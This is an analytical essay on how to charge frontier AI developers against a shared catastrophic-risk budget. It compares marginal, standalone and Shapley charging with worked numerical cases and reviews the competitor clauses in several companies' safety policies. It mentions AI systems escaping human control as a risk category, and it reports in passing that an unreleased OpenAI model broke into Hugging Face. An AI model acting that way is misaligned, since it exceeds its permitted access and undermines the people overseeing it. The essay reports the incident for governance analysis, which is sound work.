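# Gross versus counterfactual charging of AI developers against a shared catastrophic risk budget

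## What a shared risk budget is and what it means to charge a developer

A shared risk budget is the largest total probability of an AI catastrophe, over a stated period, that a society will tolerate from all AI developers combined. Every developer whose systems could cause such a catastrophe uses some of the budget. A developer's charge is the amount a rule counts it as using, and different rules give very different charges. For example, if a company's model could help someone build a biological weapon, but a rival already sells a model that gives the same help, the company may face a large charge under one rule and almost none under another.

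The developers are the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates such models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

Definitions of catastrophe differ. Two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set the threshold at events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, focuses on larger events, with economic damage in the tens of billions. Its members' policies concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks, and on AI systems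 that act autonomously against human intentions. The threshold affects how strict a risk budget is. A 1% limit on events that kill more than 50 people is stricter than a 1% limit on events that kill more than 1,000, because the first limit covers all the larger events as well as smaller ones.

### From a risk tolerance to a budget

The word "budget" comes from ordinary risk management. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) start with a risk tolerance in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a proposal from the organisation SaferAI. They define this tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, and prefer to state it as a probability and a severity per unit of time. One of their examples is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A steady 10% a year compounds to about 41%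 over five years, so the period matters as much as the percentage.

One proposal is to treat a numerical risk tolerance as a budget that developers may "spend" as they build models, up to the limit. A company that wants to improve its models' coding might set aside a larger part of the budget for the risk of cyberattacks that better coding could assist. The company then turns the budget into working limits. In one fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, must be protected by a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage under 1%.

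The definition and the picture do not quite match. The tolerance belongs to society and covers AI systems in general, but the picture shows one company dividing an allowance among the capabilities of its own models. This leaves open how much of society's tolerance that company may use. More recent work has the same gap. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) sets a risk budget for a single AI system and divides it among the system's datasets, hardware and algorithms. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, notes that society accepts risk from all the companies collectively, while most discussion looks at each company's own process. Yet its "risk budget approach" is also a method for one company, which chooses safeguards by cost and effect until its system reaches an acceptable level of risk.

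Suppose twelve developers each run a 1% annual risk of causing a catastrophe, the most their limits allow. If the catastrophes were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 11.4% a year. Independence is doubtful, since the companies train their models in similar ways and the same wrongdoer may try several of them. Without it, we can say only that the total lies between 1% and 12%. For comparison, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, reports that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% probability of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Five of the 24 risks in that study stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed that companies and governments had adopted cost-effective safeguards, though the study notes that biases may have inflated some of the judgments.

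### Whether anyone has set one

As of late 2026, no government or industry body appears to have set a numerical risk budget for several AI developers to share.

Older industries have official risk limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one per 114,155 plane-years. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. But these limits apply per flight-hour and per plant, so they do not cap the total risk, which rises with every additional flight and reactor. Even a regulator that copied them exactly for AI would be limiting each developer separately, without a shared budget.

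The closest proposal to a shared risk budget in the recent AI literature is *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), in which Anterola, Ball and colleagues set out common minimum thresholds that outsiders could check across companies. They estimate the extra harm that AI causes through cyberattacks in an average year and compare it with a $1 billion benchmark borrowed from the state laws. On their central assumptions, a model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview would stay under the benchmark only if its developer cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would bring. They describe their inputs as illustrative guesses. They also apply the benchmark to each model separately, so ten models that each just passed could together cause close to $10 billion of expected harm a year, if the harms add. Nobody could currently enforce even these common thresholds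 because, as they point out, SB 53 penalises developers for failing to follow their own frameworks, not for missing a shared standard.

There is also no agreement on who should choose the number. Campos and colleagues would leave it to regulators acting through democratically legitimate processes. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which drew on 166 experts and a public consultation, found general agreement that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, but it remained unclear what the thresholds should be. The Frontier Model Forum treats the acceptable level of risk as an open question for public debate.

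Companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is an ability that, once a model has it, triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. Meta gives the example of "PhD level proficiency in biology" in a scenario where that proficiency could help someone develop a biological weapon. Nine of the twelve policies that METR surveyed contain such thresholds. A company can test for an ability far more easily than it can estimate the probability of a disaster, but an ability is only a proxy for risk. Ziosi and colleagues observe that it often leaves out circumstances such as who is trying to do harm and how well defended the targets are. Capability thresholds are also hard to use with a shared budget, because each one yields only a yes or a no, and those results can't be added up to get a total risk.

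Each company's choice of safeguards implies some risk tolerance, but outsiders can hardly tell what it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every provider below 25% on defining its tolerance in terms that external parties can verify. So nobody has yet had to charge a developer against a shared budget using actual numbers. But a company already applies the reasoning behind counterfactual charging whenever it judges a release acceptable because it adds little to what rivals offer.

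### Three measures of one developer's risk

"This developer's risk" could mean three things, and we need to know which is meant before choosing a charging rule. Suppose two tanneries and a dyeworks discharge waste into a river, and a town downstream drinks from it. The catastrophe is a year in which the water poisons the town.

The standalone risk of the first tannery is the chance of a poisoning if it were the only plant on the river, tanning every hide in the valley and producing all the waste.

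The first tannery's attributed risk is the chance that its waste poisons the town while the other plants operate as they do now. This is normally lower than its standalone risk, because the second tannery takes half the hides and leaves the first with less waste to spill.

The first tannery's marginal risk is the chance of a poisoning with all three plants, minus the chance if that tannery had never opened. If the second tannery would otherwise have taken all the hides and kept its tanks no better, the first tannery's marginal risk is close to zero, even though its own waste may well be what poisons the town.

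Marginal risk can also be the largest of the three, as it could be for the dyeworks. Suppose its acid is harmless by itself but dissolves metals that otherwise lie inert in the tanneries' sludge. Its standalone risk is then zero, but its marginal risk is the entire danger from the dissolved metal. Economists would call the two tanneries substitutes, because each does what the other already does, and the dyeworks and the tanneries complements, because they are more dangerous together than apart. AI models can be substitutes or complements too.

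In symbols, let N be the set of all developers, and let R(S) be the probability of catastrophe over the period if only the developers in the set S operate, counted on top of whatever probability would exist with no AI developer at all. Then:

- the standalone risk of developer i is R({i});
- its marginal risk is R(N) − R(N without i);
- the total that must stay within the budget B is R(N), so the condition is R(N) ≤ B.

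Attributed risk is missing from the list because R alone does not determine it. We also need a causal account of which developer's system the catastrophe came through. If a wrongdoer used two developers' models, we must decide whether to count the event against both, in which case the attributed risks can sum to more than the total, or split it between them. People sometimes use a developer's "gross" risk to mean standalone risk and sometimes attributed risk, often without saying which.

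### Baselines

Marginal risk is a difference, and the definition above subtracts one particular thing, the world without this developer. In practice developers subtract various things. Ziosi and colleagues find four baselines in use:

- Human performance, meaning what people can do without the model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that tests of weapons-related and cyber abilities typically compare a model's output with what an internet search would turn up.
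- An earlier state of the world, such as the technology of 2023 or the time before language models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) works this way: it estimates the risk without language models from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgment, and then estimates how much the models add.
- The company's own previous model.
- Competitors' models, as they now stand.

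A fixed baseline is frozen at a date or limited to sources other than AI, so it does not change as AI improves. A rival baseline, which includes competitors' current models, moves whenever a competitor releases something, and a company that compares each model with its own last one also has a moving baseline. The choice of baseline alone can determine how much risk a model appears to add. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that an openly downloadable model adds minimal net risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Measured against the tools of 2023, the same model might add a great deal of risk.

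Some risks have no baseline without AI. If the danger is that an AI system escapes human control, there is no earlier rate of such escapes to subtract, and the *Methodology* makes an exception for these scenarios. All of that risk therefore counts as added against a fixed baseline without AI, but not necessarily against a rival baseline, because a competitor's system may already pose a similar danger.

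In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note that when a baseline includes current AI systems, it is often unclear whether it should count the company's own earlier systems or only those of its competitors. If it counts the company's own, a developer that releases ten models in small steps may never show a large increase. They also insist on stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A charge needs the absolute figure in any case, because a relative increase such as "5% more than before" can't be subtracted from a budget.

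### What a charge is for

Disagreements over charging are partly disagreements over what the charge has to accomplish. It can have three jobs, and they call for different properties.

One job of a charging rule is to keep the total risk under the cap. A river authority that gives each plant a pollution allowance wants the river to be safe if every plant stays within its allowance. To give the same assurance about risk, the charges to developers must add up to at least the total risk. If they add up to exactly the total, the rule has the full allocation property.

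Charging can also be meant to give each developer the right incentive. For that purpose, the sum of the charges matters less than how each charge changes with the developer's conduct. If the tannery's charge is the same whether or not it relines its leaking tanks, the charge gives the owner no reason to reline them.

The remaining job is to assign blame, before or after a disaster. Blame does not add up like charges to a budget, which two plants cannot each use up in full. If two plants each knowingly released enough poison to kill the town, many people would hold both fully responsible and see no contradiction in that.

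Weighting these jobs differently leads to four positions on charging. The added-risk position charges a developer only for its marginal risk, taking its rivals' conduct as given, which makes the charge counterfactual. The whole-risk position charges a developer for all the risk its systems pose, in either the standalone or the attributed sense, whatever its rivals are doing. The shared-total position divides R(N) among the developers, for example by the Shapley share, which averages a developer's marginal risk over every order in which the developers could have arrived. The mixed position either records each developer's whole and added risk separately and uses them for different decisions, or combines the two into one charge.

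## How charges for added risk can sum to almost nothing

Assigning numbers to R(S), the risk when only the developers in the set S operate, shows how the charging rules differ. R is zero when no developers operate. The cases below use invented round figures, identical developers and a risk budget of 1%.

### Four small cases

**Independent accidents.** Suppose each of five developers independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophic accident over the period. The total risk is the chance that at least one of them does, which is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.61%. Without one of the developers, it would be 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.76%. Each developer's marginal risk is the difference, which is 1.84% before rounding, and the five marginal charges sum to 9.22%.

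The marginal charges sum to 0.38 percentage points less than the total risk because a developer's marginal risk here is the chance that it has an accident and no other developer does. If a rival also has an accident, removing this developer would not have prevented the catastrophe. The marginal charges therefore leave out the 0.38% chance that two or more developers have accidents. The standalone charges sum to 10%, slightly more than the total risk, because they count those cases more than once.

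For small independent accidents, then, the choice of rule hardly matters. People sometimes guess that with n developers each one's marginal risk is about 1/n of the total, and here the guess works: a fifth of 9.61% is 1.92%. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, reason in a similar way about AI systems that escape human control. If one risky model carries a 1% chance of that, they write, two such models could double the probability. (With independent risks, the exact figure is 1.99%.)

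Now suppose the danger is a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon, and the five models are perfect substitutes, so any one of them would give him all the help he can use. The chance of catastrophe is 2% whether one model is available or all five. Removing any single developer would leave it at 2%, so every marginal charge is zero. A regulator who added up the charges would conclude that none of the 1% budget had been used, even though the actual risk was twice the budget.

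The arithmetic is correct. If any one developer withdrew, no one would be safer. Even if four withdrew, nothing would change as long as the fifth stayed. But if all five withdrew, the whole 2% risk would disappear.

The standalone charges instead overstate the total risk. Each is 2%, so they sum to 10%, five times the total. If the budget were 4%, standalone charges would allow only two developers, even though a hundred such developers would pose the same 2% risk as one.

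Williams and colleagues write that perfect substitution in cases of misuse requires wrongdoers to know that a rival's model will help them, to be able to switch to it easily, and to gain nothing from using two models together. They doubt that these conditions hold in practice.

Marginal charges can also be zero without a wrongdoer. Suppose all five developers train their models by one method, and there is a 2% chance that the method is unsafe, in which case every developer has an accident. R(S) is again 2% for any group of one or more, so every marginal charge is again zero. The only difference is that each developer has an attributed risk of 2%, because its own system goes wrong, compared with 0.4% when a terrorist picks one of the five models at random.

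In the **part-substitutes** case, each of the five developers has a 0.2% accident risk of its own, and the 2% misuse risk is still shared. These risks add up to 3% (2.98% if they are independent). Each developer's marginal risk is its own 0.2%, because the misuse risk would exist without that developer. The marginal charges sum to 1%, which equals the budget, but the total risk is three times the budget. The standalone charges are 2.2% each and sum to 11%.

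A regulator could miss this more easily than the case with perfect substitutes, where charges of zero from every developer would look odd. Here each developer reports a small positive charge, and the charges fit within the budget. The developers also can't reduce the missing 2% by preventing their own accidents. If all five halved their accident risk, the sum of their marginal charges would fall by half, to 0.5%, but the total risk would fall only to 2.5%.

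**Complements.** Finally, two developers' models may be dangerous only together. Suppose one model plans cyberattacks well but won't write the code, and the other writes code for anyone who splits the job into innocent-looking pieces. The chance of catastrophe is 1% if both models exist and zero otherwise. Each developer's standalone risk is therefore zero, but its marginal risk is 1%, since removing either model removes the danger. The total risk of 1% just fits the budget, but the marginal charges sum to 2%, so a regulator relying on them would reject a pair whose combined risk society had agreed to tolerate. Standalone charges would admit the pair even if the combined risk were 50%.

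### The charges side by side

For attributed risk, the table counts a catastrophe in full against every developer whose system it came through, on the assumption that a wrongdoer with five equally good models to choose from picks one at random. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Shapley shares (the risk each action adds, averaged over every order of arrival) to divide the risk of an extreme event among the actions of many AI agents, and notes that the shares always add up to the total risk. The developers in each case are identical, so each developer's Shapley share is the total risk divided by the number of developers.

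| Case | Total risk | Standalone: each / sum | Attributed: each / sum | Marginal: each / sum | Shapley: each / sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent accidents | 9.61% | 2% / 10% | 2% / 10% | 1.84% / 9.22% | 1.92% / 9.61% |
| Five perfect substitutes | 2% | 2% / 10% | 0.4% / 2% | 0% / 0% | 0.4% / 2% |
| Five part substitutes | 3% | 2.2% / 11% | 0.6% / 3% | 0.2% / 1% | 0.6% / 3% |
| Two complements | 1% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 2% | 1% / 2% | 0.5% / 1% |

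Any rule that treats identical developers alike and has the full allocation property would give the figures in the last column, so these cases can't show whether the Shapley share is better than another way of dividing the total. The attributed charges equal the Shapley share whenever a catastrophe comes through exactly one developer's system, and exceed it when several systems are involved, as with the complements. Splitting the charge for each such event among the developers involved would make the two columns match.

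### Why the sums come out this way

The first three cases have something in common: a developer adds less risk when more developers are already there. In symbols, take any group S, a larger group T that contains everyone in S, and a developer i who belongs to neither. Then

R(S with i) − R(S) ≥ R(T with i) − R(T).

Mathematicians call a function with this property submodular. Whenever R has it, the marginal charges sum to at most the total, and the standalone charges sum to at least the total:

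sum of marginal charges ≤ R(N) ≤ sum of standalone charges.

To prove this, we can imagine the developers arriving one at a time, in any order. The risks they add on arrival sum to R(N), because the risk starts at zero and ends at R(N). A developer's standalone risk is what it would have added if it had arrived first, so it is at least as large as what the developer adds in the chosen order. Its marginal risk is what it would have added if it had arrived last, so it is at most that large. Summed over all developers, the standalone risks are therefore at least R(N) and the marginal risks are at most R(N).

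With the five perfect substitutes, whichever developer comes first adds 2% and the others add nothing. The marginal rule charges every developer as if it came last, so the charges sum to zero. The standalone rule charges every developer as if it came first, so the charges sum to 10%. Neither sum matches the 2% total because only one developer can be first and only one can be last.

If each developer instead adds more risk when more developers are already there, every inequality in the proof reverses, so the marginal charges sum to at least the total and the standalone charges sum to at most the total, as with the two complements. If each developer always adds the same amount regardless of who else is there, all the sums equal the total and the choice of rule makes no difference.

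Both halves of the result are familiar in cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should divide what its members produce together. *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games* (2010) proves the standalone half for profits: under the submodular condition, what the members gain separately sums to at least what they gain jointly. (The paper calls such games "convex", a word most authors use for the opposite condition.) In *Construction of Compromise Values for Cooperative Games*, Gilles and van den Brink (2025) call a game essential when the standalone amounts sum to at most the total and the marginal amounts sum to at least the total, which is the pattern for complements. A player's marginal contribution is also called its "utopia" value in this literature, and it often serves as an upper bound on what the player may receive. That bound makes sense for partners who need each other, but for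 developers whose models duplicate one another, the marginal charge is a lower bound. Anyone who borrows methods from this literature therefore needs to check which kind of game they have.

Each developer's Shapley share lies between its marginal risk and its standalone risk, so the sum of the Shapley shares lies between the other two sums. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that in a submodular game, a player's average addition to a group shrinks as the group gets larger. The Shapley share is the mean of these averages over every group size, from an empty group to all the other players. It is therefore at most the standalone risk, which is what the developer adds to an empty group, and at least the marginal risk, which is what it adds to all the others.

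Under the submodular condition, the same paper notes, a developer is guaranteed to add no more risk to a larger group than to a smaller one only if the larger group contains the smaller one. A newcomer may add nothing to a pair of developers if one of them already has an almost identical model, yet add a good deal to three developers whose models all differ from its own. The number of developers in a market therefore doesn't tell us how much risk the next one will add.

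### How small the sum can get

The more closely developers duplicate one another, the further the marginal sum can fall below the total. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026), a paper on training groups of AI agents, uses a measure called total curvature that applies here. Each pairing of a developer with a group of rivals has a ratio, which is the risk the developer adds to that group divided by its standalone risk. Total curvature is one minus the smallest of these ratios. It is 0 when risks simply add up and 1 when some developer that would be dangerous alone adds nothing to some group of rivals.

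In the cases above, total curvature c is about 0.08 for the independent accidents, 0.91 for the part substitutes and 1 for the perfect substitutes. Each marginal charge is at least (1 − c) times the developer's standalone risk, and the standalone risks sum to at least the total risk R(N), so the marginal charges sum to at least (1 − c) × R(N). This lower bound is 92% of the total for the independent accidents. It is only 9% for the part substitutes, though their charges actually sum to a third of the total. Marginal charges can sum to almost nothing only when c is close to 1, which means that at least one developer's risk is almost entirely duplicated by its rivals.

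This floor assumes that no developer lowers the total. If one does, perhaps because its models help defenders more than attackers, its marginal charge is negative, and the marginal charges can sum to less than zero. The main result still holds, because its proof does not require additions to be positive.

### When the condition holds and when it fails

If no developer's actions affect whether another has an accident, accidents satisfy the submodular condition, even when they share causes. A newcomer adds the chance that it has an accident and no existing developer does, and that chance cannot rise as the group grows. Developers can therefore be complements only if they interact in some way. Either one model must change what a wrongdoer can do with another, escaped systems must help each other, or competition must make developers less careful.

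Real risks probably mix the two patterns, and then both sums can fail at once. Williams and colleagues give an example in a discussion of legal liability. A worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Suppose exposure at only one would not be enough. Then each mine's standalone risk is zero, and so is its marginal risk, because the worker would still have been exposed at the other four. Both sums are therefore zero, even though the worker is certain to fall ill.

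In an AI version, five developers each have a model, and a weapon can be built with help from any two of the five. The chance of catastrophe is 1% once at least two models are available and zero before that. If the developers arrive one at a time, the second adds 1% and the others add nothing. The second developer is a complement to the first, and later ones are substitutes for those already there. Each developer's marginal charge, the risk it adds when the other four are present, is zero. Its standalone charge, the risk it would create alone, is also zero, so charging each developer the larger of the two would still give a total of zero. The Shapley shares are 0.2% each and sum to 1%, because they average over all orders of arrival, including those in which a developer arrives second.

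### What happens when baselines update

The additions in the proof sum exactly to the total, which suggests a simple repair. A regulator could charge each developer once, on release, for what it adds to the models that already exist, and never revise the charge. With five perfect substitutes, the first developer would pay 2% and the others nothing, and the charges would account for all the risk. (Whether that is fair to the first developer is a separate matter.)

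The repair fails if developers update their baselines. Once its rivals have released their models, the first developer can redo the calculation and find that its own marginal risk is zero as well. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that when baselines include the most risk-enabling models already available, each model may look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues describe a gradual version, in which several companies each weaken their safeguards in ways that add only a little risk. Each decision looks reasonable by itself, but the increases accumulate unnoticed.

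Forecasts can reduce the charge to zero even earlier. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* leaves open whether a baseline should count the systems that competitors are expected to release. It notes that if the baseline does count them, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. If the developers of the five substitutes each expect the other four to release, all five have a marginal charge of zero before any of them has released anything.

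If the baseline were fixed and contained no AI, the same developer would report its standalone risk of 2% as its "marginal risk", which would be just as true as the 0% it reports when the baseline includes its rivals.

### A three-developer race

The cases so far involve small probabilities, but one commenter in an online argument about marginal risk used very large ones to show that a developer's marginal risk can be far less than its proportional share. In the example, three developers are trying to build a superintelligent AI capable of killing everyone. Each has an 80% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. The first to succeed decides the outcome. If its system shares human goals well enough, the system prevents the others from doing harm; otherwise, everyone dies. Each developer has only a 10% chance of getting the goals right.

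At least one of the three developers succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and 90% of those cases end in disaster, so the total risk is 89.28%. The risk would be 86.4% with two developers and 72% with one. The third developer therefore adds 2.88 percentage points. If each developer is charged only for the risk it adds to that of the other two, the three charges sum to 8.64%, less than a tenth of the total. If each is charged for the risk it would pose alone, the charges sum to 216%, which can't be a probability. An equal split would charge each developer 29.76%.

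Most of the overlap comes from each developer's 80% chance of success. The third developer adds risk only if the first two both fail, which happens 4% of the time. If each developer had only a 5% chance of success, with everything else unchanged, the total would be 12.8% and the third developer would add 4.1 points, close to its standalone risk of 4.5%. The assumption that the first to succeed decides everything matters less. Without it, if each developer independently had a 72% chance of causing the disaster, the total would be 97.8% and the third developer would still add only 5.6 points, because the total can't exceed 100% and risks this large must overlap.

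The third developer's charge stays above zero because the developers succeed or fail independently. If all three relied on the same technical breakthrough, so that either all of them succeeded or none did, the total would be 72% regardless of the number of developers, and the third would add nothing.

The example also assumes that the developers are equally careful. Suppose instead that the third had a 50% chance of getting the goals right, and that any developers that succeeded were equally likely to finish first. The total would fall to about 76%, 10 points lower than with the other two alone, because the third developer would sometimes win a race that a more dangerous rival would otherwise have won. Its marginal charge would be about −10%, even though it would run a 40% risk of killing everyone if it were the only developer. In this setup, its marginal charge turns negative once its chance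 of getting the goals right exceeds about 19%, compared with its rivals' 10%.

The example also assumes that the 80% and the 10% are the same with two developers or three. A third competitor might push the others to hurry. If its arrival cut everyone's chance of getting the goals right from 10% to 5%, the total would be 94.24%, and the third developer would add 7.84 percentage points instead of 2.88. It might also make an agreement to stop harder to reach, a possibility the example leaves out because it holds each developer's plans fixed. A counterfactual charge makes the same simplification when it takes rivals' conduct as given.

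## The case for charging only the risk a developer adds

Supporters of charging only added risk argue that a risk budget exists to protect the world, which faces the total risk regardless of which company built the model. On this view, a safeguard that leaves the total unchanged protects nobody, so requiring it wastes effort.

The substitution argument for charging only marginal risk can be illustrated with the same five perfect substitutes, which share a 2% chance that a terrorist gets help with a biological weapon. If four of the developers don't filter such requests and the fifth installs a filter that catches every one, the terrorist turns to one of the other four and the total stays at 2%. The fifth developer still spends money on the filter and loses customers, since the filter will wrongly refuse some legitimate biologists. Charging this developer the full 2% would press it to buy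 the filter anyway, whereas charging it only for marginal risk would press it to work on dangers that it alone controls, such as accidents with its own systems, where its spending does lower the total.

Williams and colleagues find similar reasoning in biosecurity research. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add fairly little risk, while work on a novel pathogen would add a new risk. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike AI companies.

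The race argument is that a careful developer may even make the world more dangerous by stopping alone. Careless companies would then build the most capable models, and the careful one would lose the revenue and the access to frontier systems that its safety research depends on. The three-developer race in the previous section worked this way when the third developer was much more careful than its rivals.

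Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues along these lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with fixed odds of disaster. Many companies can now build powerful AI, he writes, so how they build it matters enormously.

Companies often make the two arguments together, but their premises are nearly opposite. The substitution argument requires that one developer's safeguards make little difference to the total risk, while the race argument requires that it matter a great deal which developer is in front. Both can be true, but of different risks. A terrorist needs only one unprotected model, so a single company's filters may do little to stop him. If an AI system escapes human control, however, the care its own developer took may decide the outcome. A company that relies on either argument therefore needs to say which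 risk it means.

### Anthropic's clause, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. The first version, published in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor scaling up its AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless the actor was stopped. AI also had to be useful in stopping the actor, and Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities. This is a narrow form of the race argument, because Anthropic could take more risk with its own model only if doing so would help to prevent a larger danger.

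The October 2024 update replaced the emergency condition with a much more ordinary one, and Anthropic kept the new wording in its May 2025 revision. The clause applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

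This is the substitution argument, and Anthropic assumed its conclusion, since the clause did not require the company to show that the added risk would be small in the case at hand. The clause also set no minimum for the lowered safeguards, and a rival that was only "on track to imminently pass" a threshold could trigger it. But Anthropic did not treat a small added risk as settling the matter. Its promise to seek regulation implies that the total risk could be unacceptable even when Anthropic's counterfactual share of the blame was close to zero.

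Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, opens with a general form of the race argument. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others pressed on without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic presents this as a collective-action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off than a joint choice would. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and publishes reports on the risk from its models.

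The change made competitors' conduct part of Anthropic's main rule on pausing. Under the old policy, the company was to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, though a competitor's conduct might excuse it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The policy had reached at least version 3.4 by late 2026, and more changes are likely. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report on Anthropic's share-offering documents, reports that the company is considering an update to preserve human control over frontier model development.

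### OpenAI's three conditions

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, had no such clause. OpenAI added one in the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as section 4.3, "Marginal risk". The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability significantly increases the risk from existing routes to such harm, and one with "Critical" capability opens an unprecedented route.

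The clause applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, so a forecast about a rival is not enough. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area if it meets three conditions.

The first is that OpenAI assesses that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". This is a counterfactual charge, because OpenAI compares the total risk with and without its own adjustment and judges whether the difference matters. It gives no figure for a meaningful increase. Its requirement is still stricter than Anthropic's was, because OpenAI has to assess the added risk instead of presuming that it is small.

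OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment. This does not directly change the risk, but it lets outsiders count how often the company uses the clause.

Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to validate the claim. Taken strictly, the substitution argument gives no reason for this condition, since stronger safeguards than the rival's protect nobody if the rival's model is just as useful to a wrongdoer. OpenAI says the condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, which concerns what rivals may do next. The condition partly prevents this, because two companies cannot each be more protective than the other and so cannot both justify cuts by pointing at one another. But both can point at a third, careless company and keep their safeguards only slightly stronger than its own.

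Rivals count in section 4.2 as well as in section 4.3. Section 4.2 lists what OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group weighs when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The list includes "the baseline risk from other deployments", based on a review of other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and public evidence of their safeguards. None of the three conditions applies to this item. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make OpenAI's own look sufficient without a formal adjustment that OpenAI would have to acknowledge publicly.

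OpenAI mostly uses fixed baselines for its capability thresholds. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed baseline determines whether OpenAI counts a model as dangerous, and a rival baseline can then affect how much protection the model gets.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, the company was still applying the framework when it named Astra its first model with Critical capability in cybersecurity. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI announced that it was working on a framework to codify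 its use of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers sandboxes during research, monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. The post describes current practice and does not appear to replace the Preparedness Framework. *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties, also leaves the Preparedness Framework in place, since the company plans to "continue to use and evolve" it. The competitor clause in the last full version, from April 2025, therefore still seems to stand, but OpenAI could change or drop it in the rewrite.

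### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Williams and colleagues found references to competitors' models, explicit or implied, in the policies of four more companies as of October 2025.

Google DeepMind's references to other developers' safeguards have changed with each version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The first version, in May 2024, had none. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether organisations across the field adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept the reasoning in two other places. One is a general remark that certain safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them. The other concerns security against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Google DeepMind may lower the recommended security level if a model is not meaningfully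 more capable than public models with weaker security. The substitution argument is most plausible here, because a thief gains little from stealing a model if a similar one can be downloaded.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 builds the comparison into its thresholds, which depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophe scenarios. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this charges a developer only for the risk it adds, with no exceptions or conditions. If two companies have equally dangerous models, neither model is uniquely enabling and neither crosses the threshold. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test. OpenAI has to confirm a rival's failure and announce that it is departing from its normal safeguards, but under Meta's wording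 a dangerous model may never require such safeguards.

Microsoft and Amazon make weaker references to what is already available. Microsoft considers, as one factor among several, the "marginal capability uplift" that a model provides over current tools and information, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Amazon asks whether a model gives material uplift in weapons development and cyberattacks beyond publicly available research or existing tools, "such as internet search". Existing tools could include rival models, but Amazon does not say so.

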